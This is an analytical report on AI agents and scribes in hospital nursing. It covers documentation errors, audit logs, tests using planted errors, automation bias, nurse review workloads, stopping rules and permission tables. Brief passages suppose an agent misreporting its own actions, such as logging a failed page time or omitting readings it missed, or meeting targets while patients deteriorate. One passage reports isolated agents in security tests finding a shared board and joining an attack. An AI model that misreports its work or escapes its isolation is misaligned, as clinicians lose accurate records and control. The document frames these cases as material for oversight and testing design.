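An automatic timeline has to improve on the records staff already keep, which are often poor. *Real-time tablet-based resuscitation documentation by the team leader* (2016) attributes this to treatments following each other quickly, people losing their sense of time, and staff writing from memory. In *Quality of nursing records in cardiac arrest* (2026), completeness was only 68.7% before an effort to improve the records and 76.5% afterwards. Six of the earlier records had no date. Recorded times can also be impossible, as in an American registry where 11.5% of patients supposedly received treatment zero minutes after staff recognised the arrest.

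That last figure comes from *Discrepancies between Retrospective Review of “Real-Time” Electronic Health Record Documentation* (Morris, Couperus and colleagues, 2023), which also reports its own comparison. In a cardiac intensive care unit, one nurse entered events in an electronic record during each arrest, while another separately noted whether the team had met its targets. The researchers compared the two accounts for 52 arrests. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

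| Item | Observing nurse | Electronic record | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epinephrine within 5 minutes | 47 of 52 | 42 of 52 | 0.27 |
| Shock within 2 minutes, where one was needed | 4 | 5 | 0.73 |
| First heart rhythm suitable for a shock | 13 of 52 | 15 of 52 | 0.82 |

The epinephrine totals differ by only five patients, but the low kappa implies that the accounts differed for roughly nine. Some of those differences cancel out in the totals, so a hospital's overall figures can look fairly good while many individual records are wrong.

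It is not clear which account was right. The observing nurses were also treating the patient and could see the electronic record. If they were confident that epinephrine had been given on time, they could get the record changed to match. Their memory may have been more accurate than the record, but they were judging their own unit's performance.

Nurses have practical reasons for not charting during an arrest. Morris and colleagues summarise a survey by Whalen and colleagues of 432 inpatient nurses, most of whom said they filled in the same electronic module afterwards. Nearly 43% thought this made the record more accurate, partly because they could check the details with colleagues. Respondents also described slow log-ins and trouble finding the right field. Still, 23% said they had taken part in a resuscitation that was recorded inaccurately in the module.

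In simulations, live electronic entry appears much more accurate than paper. Compared with video, times entered on a tablet were off by 3 seconds and times on paper by 77 seconds. For shocks alone, the differences were 1 and 73 seconds. But a simulation lacks much of the stress and confusion of a real arrest. A small study compared six real arrests recorded on a tablet with 12 recorded on paper, using the defibrillator's timestamps as the reference. The tablet records were more accurate about heart rhythm but no more accurate about the time to the first chest compressions or the length of the resuscitation. Epinephrine times were hard to extract from either type of record.

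An agent connected to the defibrillator should therefore record shock times accurately, because the device logs each shock it delivers. Automation helps least with epinephrine, which staff already find the most difficult item to record. A nurse usually pushes it by hand, so the agent has to rely on speech, a barcode scan or a later entry.

### What AI scribes get wrong

AI scribes, which draft a note from a conversation, give the best available evidence on the errors to expect. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, checked and rated 356 draft notes from their own outpatient visits.

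| Type of error | Share of notes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18% | The note left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed |
| Invention | 11.5% | The note included advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave |
| Wrong inclusion, including wrong speaker | 9.3% | The note listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's |
| Wrong time | Not counted separately | The note confused a medicine stopped years ago with one stopped the day before |

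In 5.3% of the notes, the scribe made an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft, for example, included an instruction to start aspirin, which was not part of the plan. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes during the two-month pilot, so if the others were similar, about 400 had an error this serious before anyone corrected them. The true number may be higher, because a physician who reviews a note hours later may not remember what the scribe left out.

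*Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) reports that a scribe working in Dutch turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into the word for "plant care". That mistake is easy to catch, but a wrong time is much harder to spot because 14:58 looks as plausible as 15:04. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) warns that AI errors may be more uniform than clinicians' own and less noticeable on review, and notes that clinicians already spread errors by copying old text into new notes. In the 14 emergency departments, Kashiouris and colleagues found copied text in 9.4% of AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of the others, so scribes may reduce one kind of error while adding new ones.

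Accuracy also depends on whose speech the software processes. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a speech recogniser at a hospital in Taiwan on recordings of nurses who mixed Mandarin and English, and its transcription error rate fell from 44.8% to 6.7%. A language model then sorted the text into a standard nursing format, with a hallucination rate of 2.5%, and nurses checked each note before uploading it.

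These nurses were dictating, which is easier to transcribe than an overheard conversation. Zolnoori and colleagues tested four speech recognisers on talk between patients and home care nurses. Wolfe and Welsh (2026) report in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* that the best one got a median of 50% of words wrong for Black patients and 33% for White patients. If a system performs this unevenly on a ward, some patients will have a less reliable timeline than others.

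None of these evaluations tested a scribe during a resuscitation, when several people may talk at once. Even in emergency departments, physicians seem to use a scribe mainly in easier cases. Preiksaitis and colleagues, whose study Wolfe and Welsh review, found that physicians used one in 11.2% of 8,740 encounters, mostly for less urgent patients who did not need an interpreter.

### Who spends time on corrections

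A scribe can reduce typing without much reducing the time spent on editing. In the 14 emergency departments, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note but spent about as long editing it as their other notes. The median difference was 10 seconds, and it could plausibly have been a minute less or a minute and a half more. This measure left out the time spent writing the first version, so the scribe may still have saved time overall.

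What an AI scribe replaces also matters, because it may help a physician who has no scribe but add work for one who loses a good human scribe. Preiksaitis and colleagues found that documentation time during the shift fell from 3 minutes 50 seconds with standard notes to 2 minutes 45 seconds with AI-assisted ones. In a study by Morey and colleagues, physicians using an AI scribe spent 4.3 minutes in adult patients' notes, compared with 1.8 minutes when using a human scribe.

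Nurses' reports are mixed. In Taiwan, 91 of 120 nurses said that the dictation system reduced their workload and made records more complete. EMJ's *AI Speech Assistant Saves Nursing Time* reports that documentation took about 15 minutes less per morning shift after nurses at 14 German long-term care facilities started using a speech assistant. HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing* reports a reduction of 36.3 minutes per 12-hour shift, but researchers got this figure by projecting their results onto a whole hospital system. A randomised trial for inpatient nurses began in May 2026, with a target of 250 participants (University of Wisconsin, Madison's *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time*).

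Other nurses describe correction as extra work. The fictional nurse in Wells and Park never wanted an office job but spends much of her shift at a screen "fixing outputs". In a statement, National Nurses United lists reviewing AI recommendations for errors among the tasks that could make working conditions harder. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse and a vice president of the union, said that automated handoff reports from the emergency department sometimes lack critical information (ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*). Previously, the receiving nurse could ask the emergency nurse questions. Breslin's complaint suggests that editing times don't measure the whole problem, because nurses cannot correct an omission they don't know about.

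Paediatric nurses who reviewed 117 AI-generated summaries of operations found that the software could make surgeons' notes clearer, though they had questions about accuracy and timeliness (Hagland, 2026, *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*). Clearer notes are useful, but the clarity can also make a wrong detail more convincing.

### The audit log and the clinical narrative

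A hospital needs two records of an agent's work. The clinical narrative records, for the next clinician, what happened to the patient and why staff acted as they did. The system's audit log lists what data the agent read, what it did and when.

The log can contain facts that no reader could get from the note, such as what the software did. Kashiouris and colleagues used system data to find out which notes involved AI, how many characters the clinician typed, and how long each note was open for active editing. But a log can show that a nurse scanned an antibiotic at 14:57 without showing that the drip then came loose, or that the nurse waited because the patient had mentioned an allergy. An investigator who has only the log may therefore mistake a careful decision for a delay.

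The difference matters most when an agent records its own actions. Suppose an agent pages the rapid response team at 02:10, but a network fault blocks the message. The agent tries again at 02:16, the page goes through, and the team arrives at 02:24. If the agent writes "team paged at 02:10, arrived at 02:24", it records the time of the failed attempt, and the team seems to have taken 14 minutes when it took eight. A reader would then attribute six minutes of software delay to the staff.

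"Nurse notified" is a similar problem if the message went to a phone that nobody checked. The agent may also leave out its own failures. If it read a heart rate of 135 at 01:40 but did not identify it as dangerous, its narrative may not mention the reading. A language model asked later to explain an action may give a plausible reason that has little to do with what triggered it.

Such errors can affect later decisions. An agent that reads its own "nurse notified" entry an hour later may decide not to send another alert. ICUGuardian has a related weakness because it bases its 12-hour summaries on a running record that its own agents keep.

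### Safeguards for an automatic timeline

The audit log should sit in a separate system where the agent can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Neither the vendor nor the ward should be able to alter it. For each action, the log should store the data the agent used, the software version, the time of every attempt, and whether anyone received and opened the message. In the paging example, this would show the failed attempt at 02:10. The hospital must be able to read the log without the vendor's help, particularly when the vendor's product may be at fault.

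Each entry in the narrative should show who or what wrote it, where the information came from, and which of the three times it gives. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a timeline that an agent assembles from years of notes. One event is labeled with its date, its source (the neurology department), and the person who reported it (the patient's wife). These labels should stay with the text when someone copies it, so that no one later mistakes a guess from overheard speech for an established fact.

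Readings directly from a device can enter the timeline immediately, marked as unconfirmed. An event the agent infers from speech should be added only after someone who was there confirms it. If information is missing, the agent should leave a visible gap. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* (2026) describes a scribe that does this. When a safety-critical detail is missing, the draft keeps a marker for the supervisor to fill in before submitting the report.

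A signature should mean that the signer read the entry and knows whether it is true. At Advocate Health, the nurse who gave the care must review and edit every draft, according to *AI won't fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*, a Fierce Healthcare opinion piece that defends the technology. But whether someone edited a draft is poor evidence of whether they read it carefully. Physicians in the California study left 14.9% of notes unchanged, but 68% of the notes they rated had no problems, so those who changed nothing may have read carefully. Someone who does edit a draft can fix a spelling mistake and miss a wrong dose.

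A better approach is to ask each clinician to confirm a few specific entries. Suppose the timeline of a cardiac arrest has 40 entries and each takes six seconds to check. One nurse would need four minutes to check them all, including entries for events the nurse never saw. The nurse who gave the drugs could instead confirm the eight drug entries in 48 seconds, and the physician who ran the resuscitation could confirm the rhythms and shocks. Each should be able to answer "I did not see this" without holding up the rest of the record.

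A corrected entry should show the original, the new version, the reason for the change, when it was made and who made it. This would have helped in the cardiac intensive care unit, where a nurse's confident memory could change the recorded timing of epinephrine. In the sepsis example, the entry would show 14:58 from the pump and 15:04 as the correction, with a note that the pump's clock was six minutes slow. If a correction affects current treatment, for example by showing that a recorded dose was never given, the system should also alert the patient's current nurse.

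## Testing whether clinicians can really check the agent

Pended orders, confirmed timeline entries and reviewed team calls all rely on a clinician to notice when the agent is wrong. Hospitals often assume this happens, although they can measure how often it does.

### Five conditions for a real check

As the sorting of actions showed, a reviewer needs the right information, enough time, the skill to judge the action and the power to stop it. To really check the agent, the reviewer must also be able to refuse without fear of punishment. El Arab and colleagues similarly propose that whoever is accountable for a risk should have the authority and practical capacity to control it.

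Each condition can fail in a different way. Several measurements below use planted errors, which are drafts the hospital knows are wrong and inserts to see whether reviewers reject them.

| Condition | How it fails | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The nurse checks a dose against the same wrong weight that the agent used | Share of planted errors caught when only the bedside or a second source reveals them |
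| Time | Drafts arrive faster than anyone can read them | Seconds per approval, compared with the time a careful reading takes |
| Skill | A new nurse has to judge an unfamiliar treatment | Share of planted errors caught, by experience and type of action |
| Power to stop | The action has already taken effect, or only someone else can cancel it | Time between an objection and the actual stop, in drills |
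| No penalty | Approving takes one click, while refusing brings a form and a call from a manager | Override rate before and after managers start asking about refusals, plus anonymous interviews |

Hart had the information and the skill to refuse fluids for the dialysis patient, but needed a physician's support to settle the matter.

The override rate is easy to collect, but a low rate can mean either that the agent is rarely wrong or that reviewers miss its errors. Suppose 5% of an agent's drafts are wrong. A nurse who catches 90% of the errors overrides 4.5% of all drafts, and a nurse who catches 20% overrides 1%. But a careful nurse whose agent is wrong only about 1% of the time also overrides about 1%. Planting errors in the drafts can help distinguish careful reviewers with a good agent from careless reviewers with a worse one.

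In live use, the system has to stop a planted draft from taking effect even if someone approves it. For drugs, a simulator is safer. Nurses should know that the hospital plants errors, and managers should not use the results to discipline individuals, because discipline would bring back the fear of punishment.

The tests should also include patients for whom the agent produces no alert or draft. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on clinical judgement in nursing, describes a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". This is also automation bias, but override rates and approval times would not reveal it because the nurse has no draft to approve or reject.

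### Two live studies of nurses supervising AI

In the reception trial that El Arab and colleagues reviewed, nurses saw only the chatbot replies that the software flagged as uncertain or potentially harmful. The trial, *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), randomised 2,185 patients at a hospital in Shenzhen and analysed 2,164. Half put their questions to a nurse. The others spoke to the chatbot, and a nurse stepped in only after an alert.

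The published percentages imply that the alert fired for 36 of 1,080 patients and was right 34 times. The researchers later identified 40 replies that should have triggered it, so it missed six, or 15%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from 6% to 30%. The nurses could not have caught those six replies because the system never showed the replies to them.

The trial's supplement lists phrases, such as "I'm not sure", that help to find replies in which the chatbot expresses uncertainty. Searching for these phrases would miss false answers that are stated confidently.

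Patients rated their satisfaction with the chatbot and nurse together at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for nurses alone. Twenty nurses rotated between the two groups every four hours, and the analysis does not appear to have allowed for similarities between patients who saw the same nurse or came during the same shift, which can make results look more certain than they are. Each nurse covered about 54 patients per group. If differences between nurses explained 5% of the variation in ratings, 1,080 patients would provide only as much information as about 300 independent ones.

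The difference in satisfaction is large enough that it would probably remain after this correction. The safety ratings were almost equal, at 4.03 and 4.00, but a proper analysis would make it harder to rule out a real difference in either direction.

In the second study, Kini and colleagues tested a voice system at Mount Sinai that phoned patients before a heart procedure, gave them instructions and asked about medicines and allergies. The system made 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients and was not allowed to give advice about medication. A registered nurse checked every encounter before the report entered the record.

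Reliability problems affected 6.0% of calls in the first 90 days and 3.0% (24 of 800) in the next 90. Technical errors affected 21 calls (2.6%) in the second period. According to *Voice AI Supports Pre-Procedural Cardiac Calls*, an article on HealthManagement.org, six calls in the first period ended early after the software gave a wrong or unsupported answer, such as a wrong callback number. Nurses corrected all six, and no call in the second period ended early for this reason.

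These figures show how often the system failed, but not how many of its mistakes the nurses missed. The count of six also leaves out any wrong answers in completed calls. Nurses had to approve what went into the medical record, but they read the transcript only after the patient had heard the answer, so correcting a mistake with the patient depended on a callback.

The reported time saving is weak evidence. The researchers estimated that the new process took 8.9 minutes of nursing time per patient, compared with 20 minutes for the old calls. They calculated the first figure from the times at which nurses signed reports, leaving out gaps of 40 minutes or more, and based the second on nurses' own estimates. Leaving out long gaps removes lunch breaks, but it may also remove the hardest cases. If nine reports take 8 minutes each and a tenth takes 48, the average is 12 minutes, but it drops to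 8 if the longest report is left out. No group of patients received the old calls during the study, so the researchers could not compare the two directly.

A trial can also test whether human help adds anything. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot alone, use it with staff support, or see a specialist without it. They found equivalent outcomes with and without support and concluded that the chatbot could operate autonomously. El Arab and colleagues object that failing to find a difference does not prove equivalence unless researchers define in advance the largest difference they would accept as equivalent. The trial also did not measure diagnostic safety, where a human check might matter most.

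### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Recent experiments measure this more directly, because the researchers knew which advice was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions.

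Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the other cases were unaffected, scores on the flawed ones were about 28 points lower. Using the tool was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants used it.

Physicians can still wrongly defer to an AI system that cites its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, looked at an AI system's answer and its sources, and could then change their own answers. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

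In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the misleading cases may also have been harder. Still, a hospital that adds citations to an agent's drafts should plant some errors with plausible citations to test whether clinicians catch them.

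These physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which probably made wrong advice easier to resist. A nurse who opens a finished draft hasn't committed to an answer beforehand.

Some studies report much lower figures. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, and 0.2% met a strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue gave up a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%).

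Both figures are shares of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers accept a third of its errors, only about 0.7% of all decisions are wrong. So an overall figure this low can come from an accurate model with weak reviewers. To estimate the reviewers' catch rate, a hospital has to divide the number of AI errors they caught by the number they reviewed.

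The tumour study gives two more reasons for caution. Wrong advice spoiled 38 correct judgements, while correct advice fixed only 29 wrong ones. Time pressure also seems to have made the errors that followed wrong advice larger, though it did not make experts accept wrong advice more often.

Experience helps clinicians catch AI errors, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. When the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often, but an agent that works well for weeks builds trust in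 the same way. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, found that wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students.

Warnings about particular cases can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other types of language model. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points. The traffic light would be less useful if all the models read the same wrong chart.

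None of these experiments tested nurses approving an agent's drafts, so hospitals cannot use them to estimate what share of errors nurses would catch. The experiments were also too short to show whether reviewers get worse at catching errors the longer they do the work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that researchers had rarely examined loss of skill and had not systematically followed clinicians over time to measure it.

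### A time budget for one nurse

A nurse's catch rate also depends on how many drafts arrive. Suppose a nurse has five patients who each need ten minutes of care an hour, which leaves ten minutes for the agent. A careful check takes two minutes and catches 90% of wrong drafts. A glance takes five seconds and catches 20%. The nurse carefully checks as many drafts as time allows and glances at the rest. If one draft in 20 is wrong, the results are as follows.

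| Drafts an hour | Careful checks an hour | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong drafts approved in a 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 90% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 53% | 2.8 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 35% | 7.8 |
| 40 | 3.5 | 26% | 17.7 |

When the number of drafts rises from five an hour to ten, the nurse approves about nine times as many errors, although the agent is no less accurate and the nurse works just as hard. At 20 drafts an hour, the nurse only glances at nearly four in five, so approval is largely a formality. The third column is r from the earlier threshold rule, so a hospital that measures r on a quiet ward cannot assume the same value on a busy one.

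These assumptions are illustrative, and two minutes per review may be too low. The telephone study estimated 8.9 minutes per patient, including callbacks. At that rate, one review would take nearly all the nurse's spare time for the hour.

Drafts also come in bursts. When a patient deteriorates, an agent might send six within a few minutes, just when the nurse has the least time to read them. At two minutes each, reading them would take 12 minutes, during which the patient would not have the nurse's full attention.

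Checking ten drafts an hour carefully would take a nurse 20 minutes, but the nurse has only ten minutes. Telling nurses to be more careful will not give them more time. The hospital could have the agent send fewer drafts, or mark those that could do the most harm. If four of the ten drafts involve drugs, the nurse can check those four carefully and glance at the rest. On a ward with six such nurses, checking every draft carefully would take an extra hour of work every hour, which would require one more nurse.

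### When one error can reach every patient

The time budget treats each wrong draft as a separate event. Park and Newbold (2026), in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, argue that an agent's errors may be linked. Their editorial starts from nurse staffing ratios. If each nurse has four patients, one nurse's lapse affects at most four people, and a colleague or the next shift may catch it. An agent that serves a whole hospital could make the same misjudgement about every patient at once. If the agent fails to call for help, colleagues may have nothing to notice.

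This could happen even if the agent were more reliable than the nurses. Imagine 300 patients and 75 nurses with four patients each. On any day, each nurse has a 2% chance of a lapse that affects all four, while the agent has a 1% chance of a fault that affects all 300. On average, the nurses' lapses affect six patients a day and the agent's faults affect three. But the nurses' lapses would almost never affect more than 40 patients in one day, whereas on three or four days a year the agent would affect all 300 at once, more than any rapid response team could visit.

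The example exaggerates the contrast, because human errors are not fully independent either. Nurses share protocols, training and understaffed nights, so a bad protocol can lead a whole ward to make the same mistake. Park and Newbold also present their argument as a hypothesis about a risk that nobody has yet observed in nursing at scale.

One reply is that shared software can also be corrected everywhere at once, while a hospital has to retrain nurses one by one. The telephone study partly supports this, since reliability problems halved after the team improved the system. An audit log can also help staff find every patient a fault affected, which is much harder with human lapses.

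The strength of this reply depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed. If a fault affects six patients a day, staff who find it on the first day have six patients to check, but after a month they have 180. A wrong dose may soon show up in a patient's symptoms or a pharmacist's query, but if the agent fails to make a call it should have made, staff may think they are just having a quiet night. A faulty correction also spreads as fast as a good one. Shared software is therefore safer when people notice errors quickly, but riskier when errors leave no visible sign.

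Park and Newbold raise another objection themselves. In 2018 the nursing researcher Linda Aiken said that every new hospital technology had created more work for nurses, and that she could not name one that had saved them time. If agents follow that pattern, nurses will keep supervising them closely and staffing ratios will still limit risk. Park and Newbold suspect that agents are different because they can act without an operator, but they accept that they may be wrong and propose a test. Their hypothesis fails if adverse events on units with agents are as spread out across patients and shifts as on similar units without them.

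Their advice applies either way. Hospitals should treat oversight as work and assign staff to it, because meeting a staffing ratio does not guarantee that anyone has time to spare. They cite a survey of 122 British acute hospitals in which 82% of wards met the recommended ratio by day, yet the hospitals had about 12% fewer hours than they needed for direct nursing care. They also borrow a principle from Toyota, whose machines stopped and alerted a worker when something went wrong, so one person could safely tend many of them.

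### Testing before launch

Testing an agent's parts separately is not enough. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), which maps 262 papers on testing agents and related systems, explains that an agent can take different paths from the same starting point, and that failures often arise between its parts or between the agent and its users. A hospital should therefore run each test case several times, from the first chart reading to the nurse's response, and include cases in which a message fails or a result arrives late.

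Testers should also look for ways the agent could meet its target while harming patients. Park and Newbold give the example of a scheduling system that has to cut evening staff costs while keeping recorded indicators within range. It could succeed while patients deteriorated in ways those indicators did not capture in time.

The next stage is silent running, the "shadow deployment" that the FDA describes. The hospital uses it to estimate the agent's accuracy and to measure how many drafts each nurse would receive, including at night and during emergencies, so that managers can fill in the time budget before anyone depends on the agent. If clinicians review 300 silent drafts and find no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous drafts could still be about 1%.

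During this stage, the hospital should also time nurses' existing tasks and record how much care they have to leave undone. It cannot reconstruct these figures after launch, and without them it will not be able to tell whether the agent saved work or merely moved it.

### Limited units, audits and stopping rules

The agent can then go live on one or two wards, with planted errors to measure how often clinicians catch them and drills to test whether nurses can stop the agent. If the results are good, the hospital can add wards a few at a time. Software updates should be introduced the same way, to limit how many patients a bad update can reach. This delays corrections on some wards, so an urgent fix may justify an exception.

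After launch, clinicians should regularly audit a random sample of the agent's work, including cases in which it did nothing. The sample has to be large to catch rare misses. In the reception trial, the six missed replies were among 1,044 that triggered no alert, so an auditor who read 100 of these at random would have had about a 55% chance of finding none. Reading more cases from high-risk patients would make misses easier to find, as would checking every unexpected transfer to intensive care for a warning the agent should have given.

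Testing has to continue because models, staff and patients change. Mirto and colleagues found that only 14 of the 262 papers they examined dealt mainly with whether an agent's performance holds up over time, so hospitals have little research to guide how often they repeat their tests.

The hospital should write down its conditions for stopping before launch, while nobody has a successful rollout to defend. For example:

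- If the agent takes any action outside its permissions, staff switch it off on every ward, even if no patient was harmed.
- If the same kind of error reaches two patients in a week, staff suspend that action and use the audit log to look for others.
- If reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors in a month, the hospital reduces the number of drafts or adds staff, and suspends high-risk drafts until the rate recovers.
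- If the vendor changes the underlying model, the new version returns to silent running.

The 80% rule is reliable only with enough planted errors. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so a small ward may have to pool results over several months or with similar wards. Staff also need to practise working without the agent, because a nurse who no longer remembers how to do its tasks will hesitate to switch it off.

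## Assigning duties before the agent is switched on

A stopping rule protects patients only if a specific person is responsible for applying it. If an agent starts paging the response team for healthy patients overnight, the ward needs to know who can switch that function off and who must explain the next day why it was on. Hospitals can settle both questions before launch in a permission table with one row for each action the agent may take.

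In *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents*, the consultant Tsipursky (2026) proposes a similar document. Tsipursky points out that hospitals already control which records a program can open, but that this access does not settle what the program may do. An agent that can read a chart may or may not be allowed to message the patient, hand a task to another agent or prepare an order. The article cites a September 2026 survey of 250 American healthcare leaders, in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and 44% were piloting them. In the same survey, 72% reported AI tools or agents running without formal approval from the IT department. Nobody will have assigned duties for an agent that was never approved, so a hospital should start by finding out what it already runs.

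### A permission table for three actions

The example below covers a team call, a pended fluid order and a timeline entry, with illustrative numbers. Each action has its own column to keep the entries readable, though a hospital with dozens of actions would give each one a row.

| | Page the rapid response team | Prepare an order for a fluid bolus | Add an entry to the clinical timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
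| Trigger | NEWS2 score of 7 or more, or a fluid order that nobody has answered | Systolic blood pressure below 90 on two readings five minutes apart | A team call or cardiac arrest |
| Data the agent may use | Vital signs, earlier calls, decisions about comfort care; no unconfirmed timeline entries | Vital signs, weight, kidney results, diagnoses, the nurse's answers to bedside questions | Monitor, defibrillator and pump data; speech in the room during the emergency |
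| Limits | After four calls in an hour, the charge nurse approves each further one | Half a litre at most; no draft for a patient on dialysis, only a page to the prescriber | The agent may add entries but not delete or overwrite them |
| Approver | Nobody beforehand; the team's lead nurse reviews every call the same day | The prescriber caring for the patient | The clinician who gave the treatment or saw the event |
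| If nobody replies | The agent pages again after two minutes and alerts the hospital operator; a call awaiting the charge nurse goes out after two minutes | A second prescriber gets the order after five minutes; after ten it expires and the agent pages the team | Device readings stay marked as unconfirmed; events inferred from speech stay out of the record |
| Named owner | Head of the rapid response service | Lead physician for the wards | Lead nurse for clinical records |
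| Who can stop it | The bedside nurse or the team can cancel a call; the charge nurse can suspend automatic calls on the ward | The nurse can pause the infusion; the prescriber or pharmacist can reject the draft | Anyone treating the patient can turn off the microphone |
| Review date | Three months after launch, and after any software change | Monthly for the first three months, and after any software change | After the first 20 emergencies, and after any software change |

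The owner's entry should contain a person's name and telephone number, with a deputy for nights and holidays. A committee can approve the table but should not be listed as the owner, because staff need someone they can call. The owner also needs the power to change or suspend the permission without asking the vendor or the manager who bought the product.

The "if nobody replies" entry will matter often. Suppose each of the two prescribers answers 80% of requests in time. If their replies are independent, both will miss 4% of orders. At ten orders a day, that is one unanswered order every two and a half days on average. On a busy night, whatever delays one prescriber probably delays the other too. If the second prescriber answers only half of the orders the first one misses, an average of one order a day goes unanswered.

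The rows also have to fit together. If the fluid order goes unanswered, the agent pages the team, which it can do only because the team-call row lists an unanswered order as a trigger. If a different group had filled in each row, the order might have expired with nobody authorised to receive the next message.

Connected agents can create the opposite problem, in which their separate permissions combine into something nobody approved. A timeline agent might pick up a blood pressure reading from the next bed, and a second agent might then call the team while a third drafts an order for fluids. The team-call row therefore excludes unconfirmed timeline entries. Tsipursky describes an extreme case from cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared message board and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company. Ward agents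 with narrow permissions are unlikely to do anything like that, but hospitals should still test them together.

### Recommending, authorising and carrying out

Someone recommends a treatment, someone with the authority approves it, and someone carries it out. Without an agent, a nurse might suggest fluids, a physician order them, and the nurse start the infusion. It is usually clear who did what, because people have to speak to each other or sign something. An agent can combine these steps so that the record shows only that the patient received fluids.

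Since software cannot answer for anything, every step that it performs also needs a person's name.

| Action | Recommendation | Authorisation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team call | The agent; the head of the response service answers for the score and threshold | The head of the response service, in advance | The agent; the IT manager on duty answers for delivery of the page |
| Fluid bolus | The agent; the lead physician answers for the drafting rules | The prescriber, for this patient | The nurse who starts the infusion |
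| Timeline entry | The agent; the lead nurse for records answers for how it drafts | The clinician who confirms the entry | The record system; the IT manager answers for storage |

Recording a separate name for the recommendation, the approval and the delivery of a treatment helps the hospital fix the right problem. Suppose a patient receives too much fluid. If the agent read an old weight, the hospital needs better data. If the prescriber had the right weight but overlooked heart failure, it needs a better approval screen. If the nurse set the pump to twice the ordered rate, it needs a safer pump setting. A hospital that records only one name will probably record the nurse's, because the nurse touched the patient last.

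One person can sometimes fill two roles, as when a prescriber asks the agent for a draft and then signs it. The agent should never authorise its own recommendation. This holds even for an automatic team call, which the head of the response service authorised months earlier by signing the row. The head therefore answers for an unnecessary call that stayed within the limits, even if a nurse was at the bedside when it went out.

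### What nurses answer for

Under the American Nurses Association's *Code of Ethics for Nurses* (2025), nurses are always accountable for their own judgements, decisions and actions, including a decision not to act. This continues when "system or technology failure" occurs, although an institution may sometimes share the responsibility. The code makes nurses accountable for their practice, which is narrower than everything the software does. For the three actions in the table, a hospital could divide the duties like this:

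- After an automatic call, the nurse goes to the patient and tells the team what the score has missed. The nurse does not answer for the threshold, or for a page that never left the server.
- Before a fluid order, the nurse looks for a dialysis catheter and reports truthfully. The prescriber answers for the decision to give fluid.
- In the timeline, the nurse answers for the entries that he or she confirmed, and for pointing out any that are plainly wrong.

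Nurses also keep their duty to call for help when a patient worries them, whatever the agent does. If a network fault blocks the agent's page, a nurse who was with the patient, saw a score of 7 and waited for the software would have to explain the wait. But if the nurse was busy with another patient, and managers had told the ward that the agent now handled these calls, the owner of that permission should do most of the explaining.

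AI documentation can expand nurses' duties without anyone deciding to expand them. According to *AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors*, an article for nurses, nurses must review and co-sign AI-written notes and therefore carry full responsibility for text they did not write.

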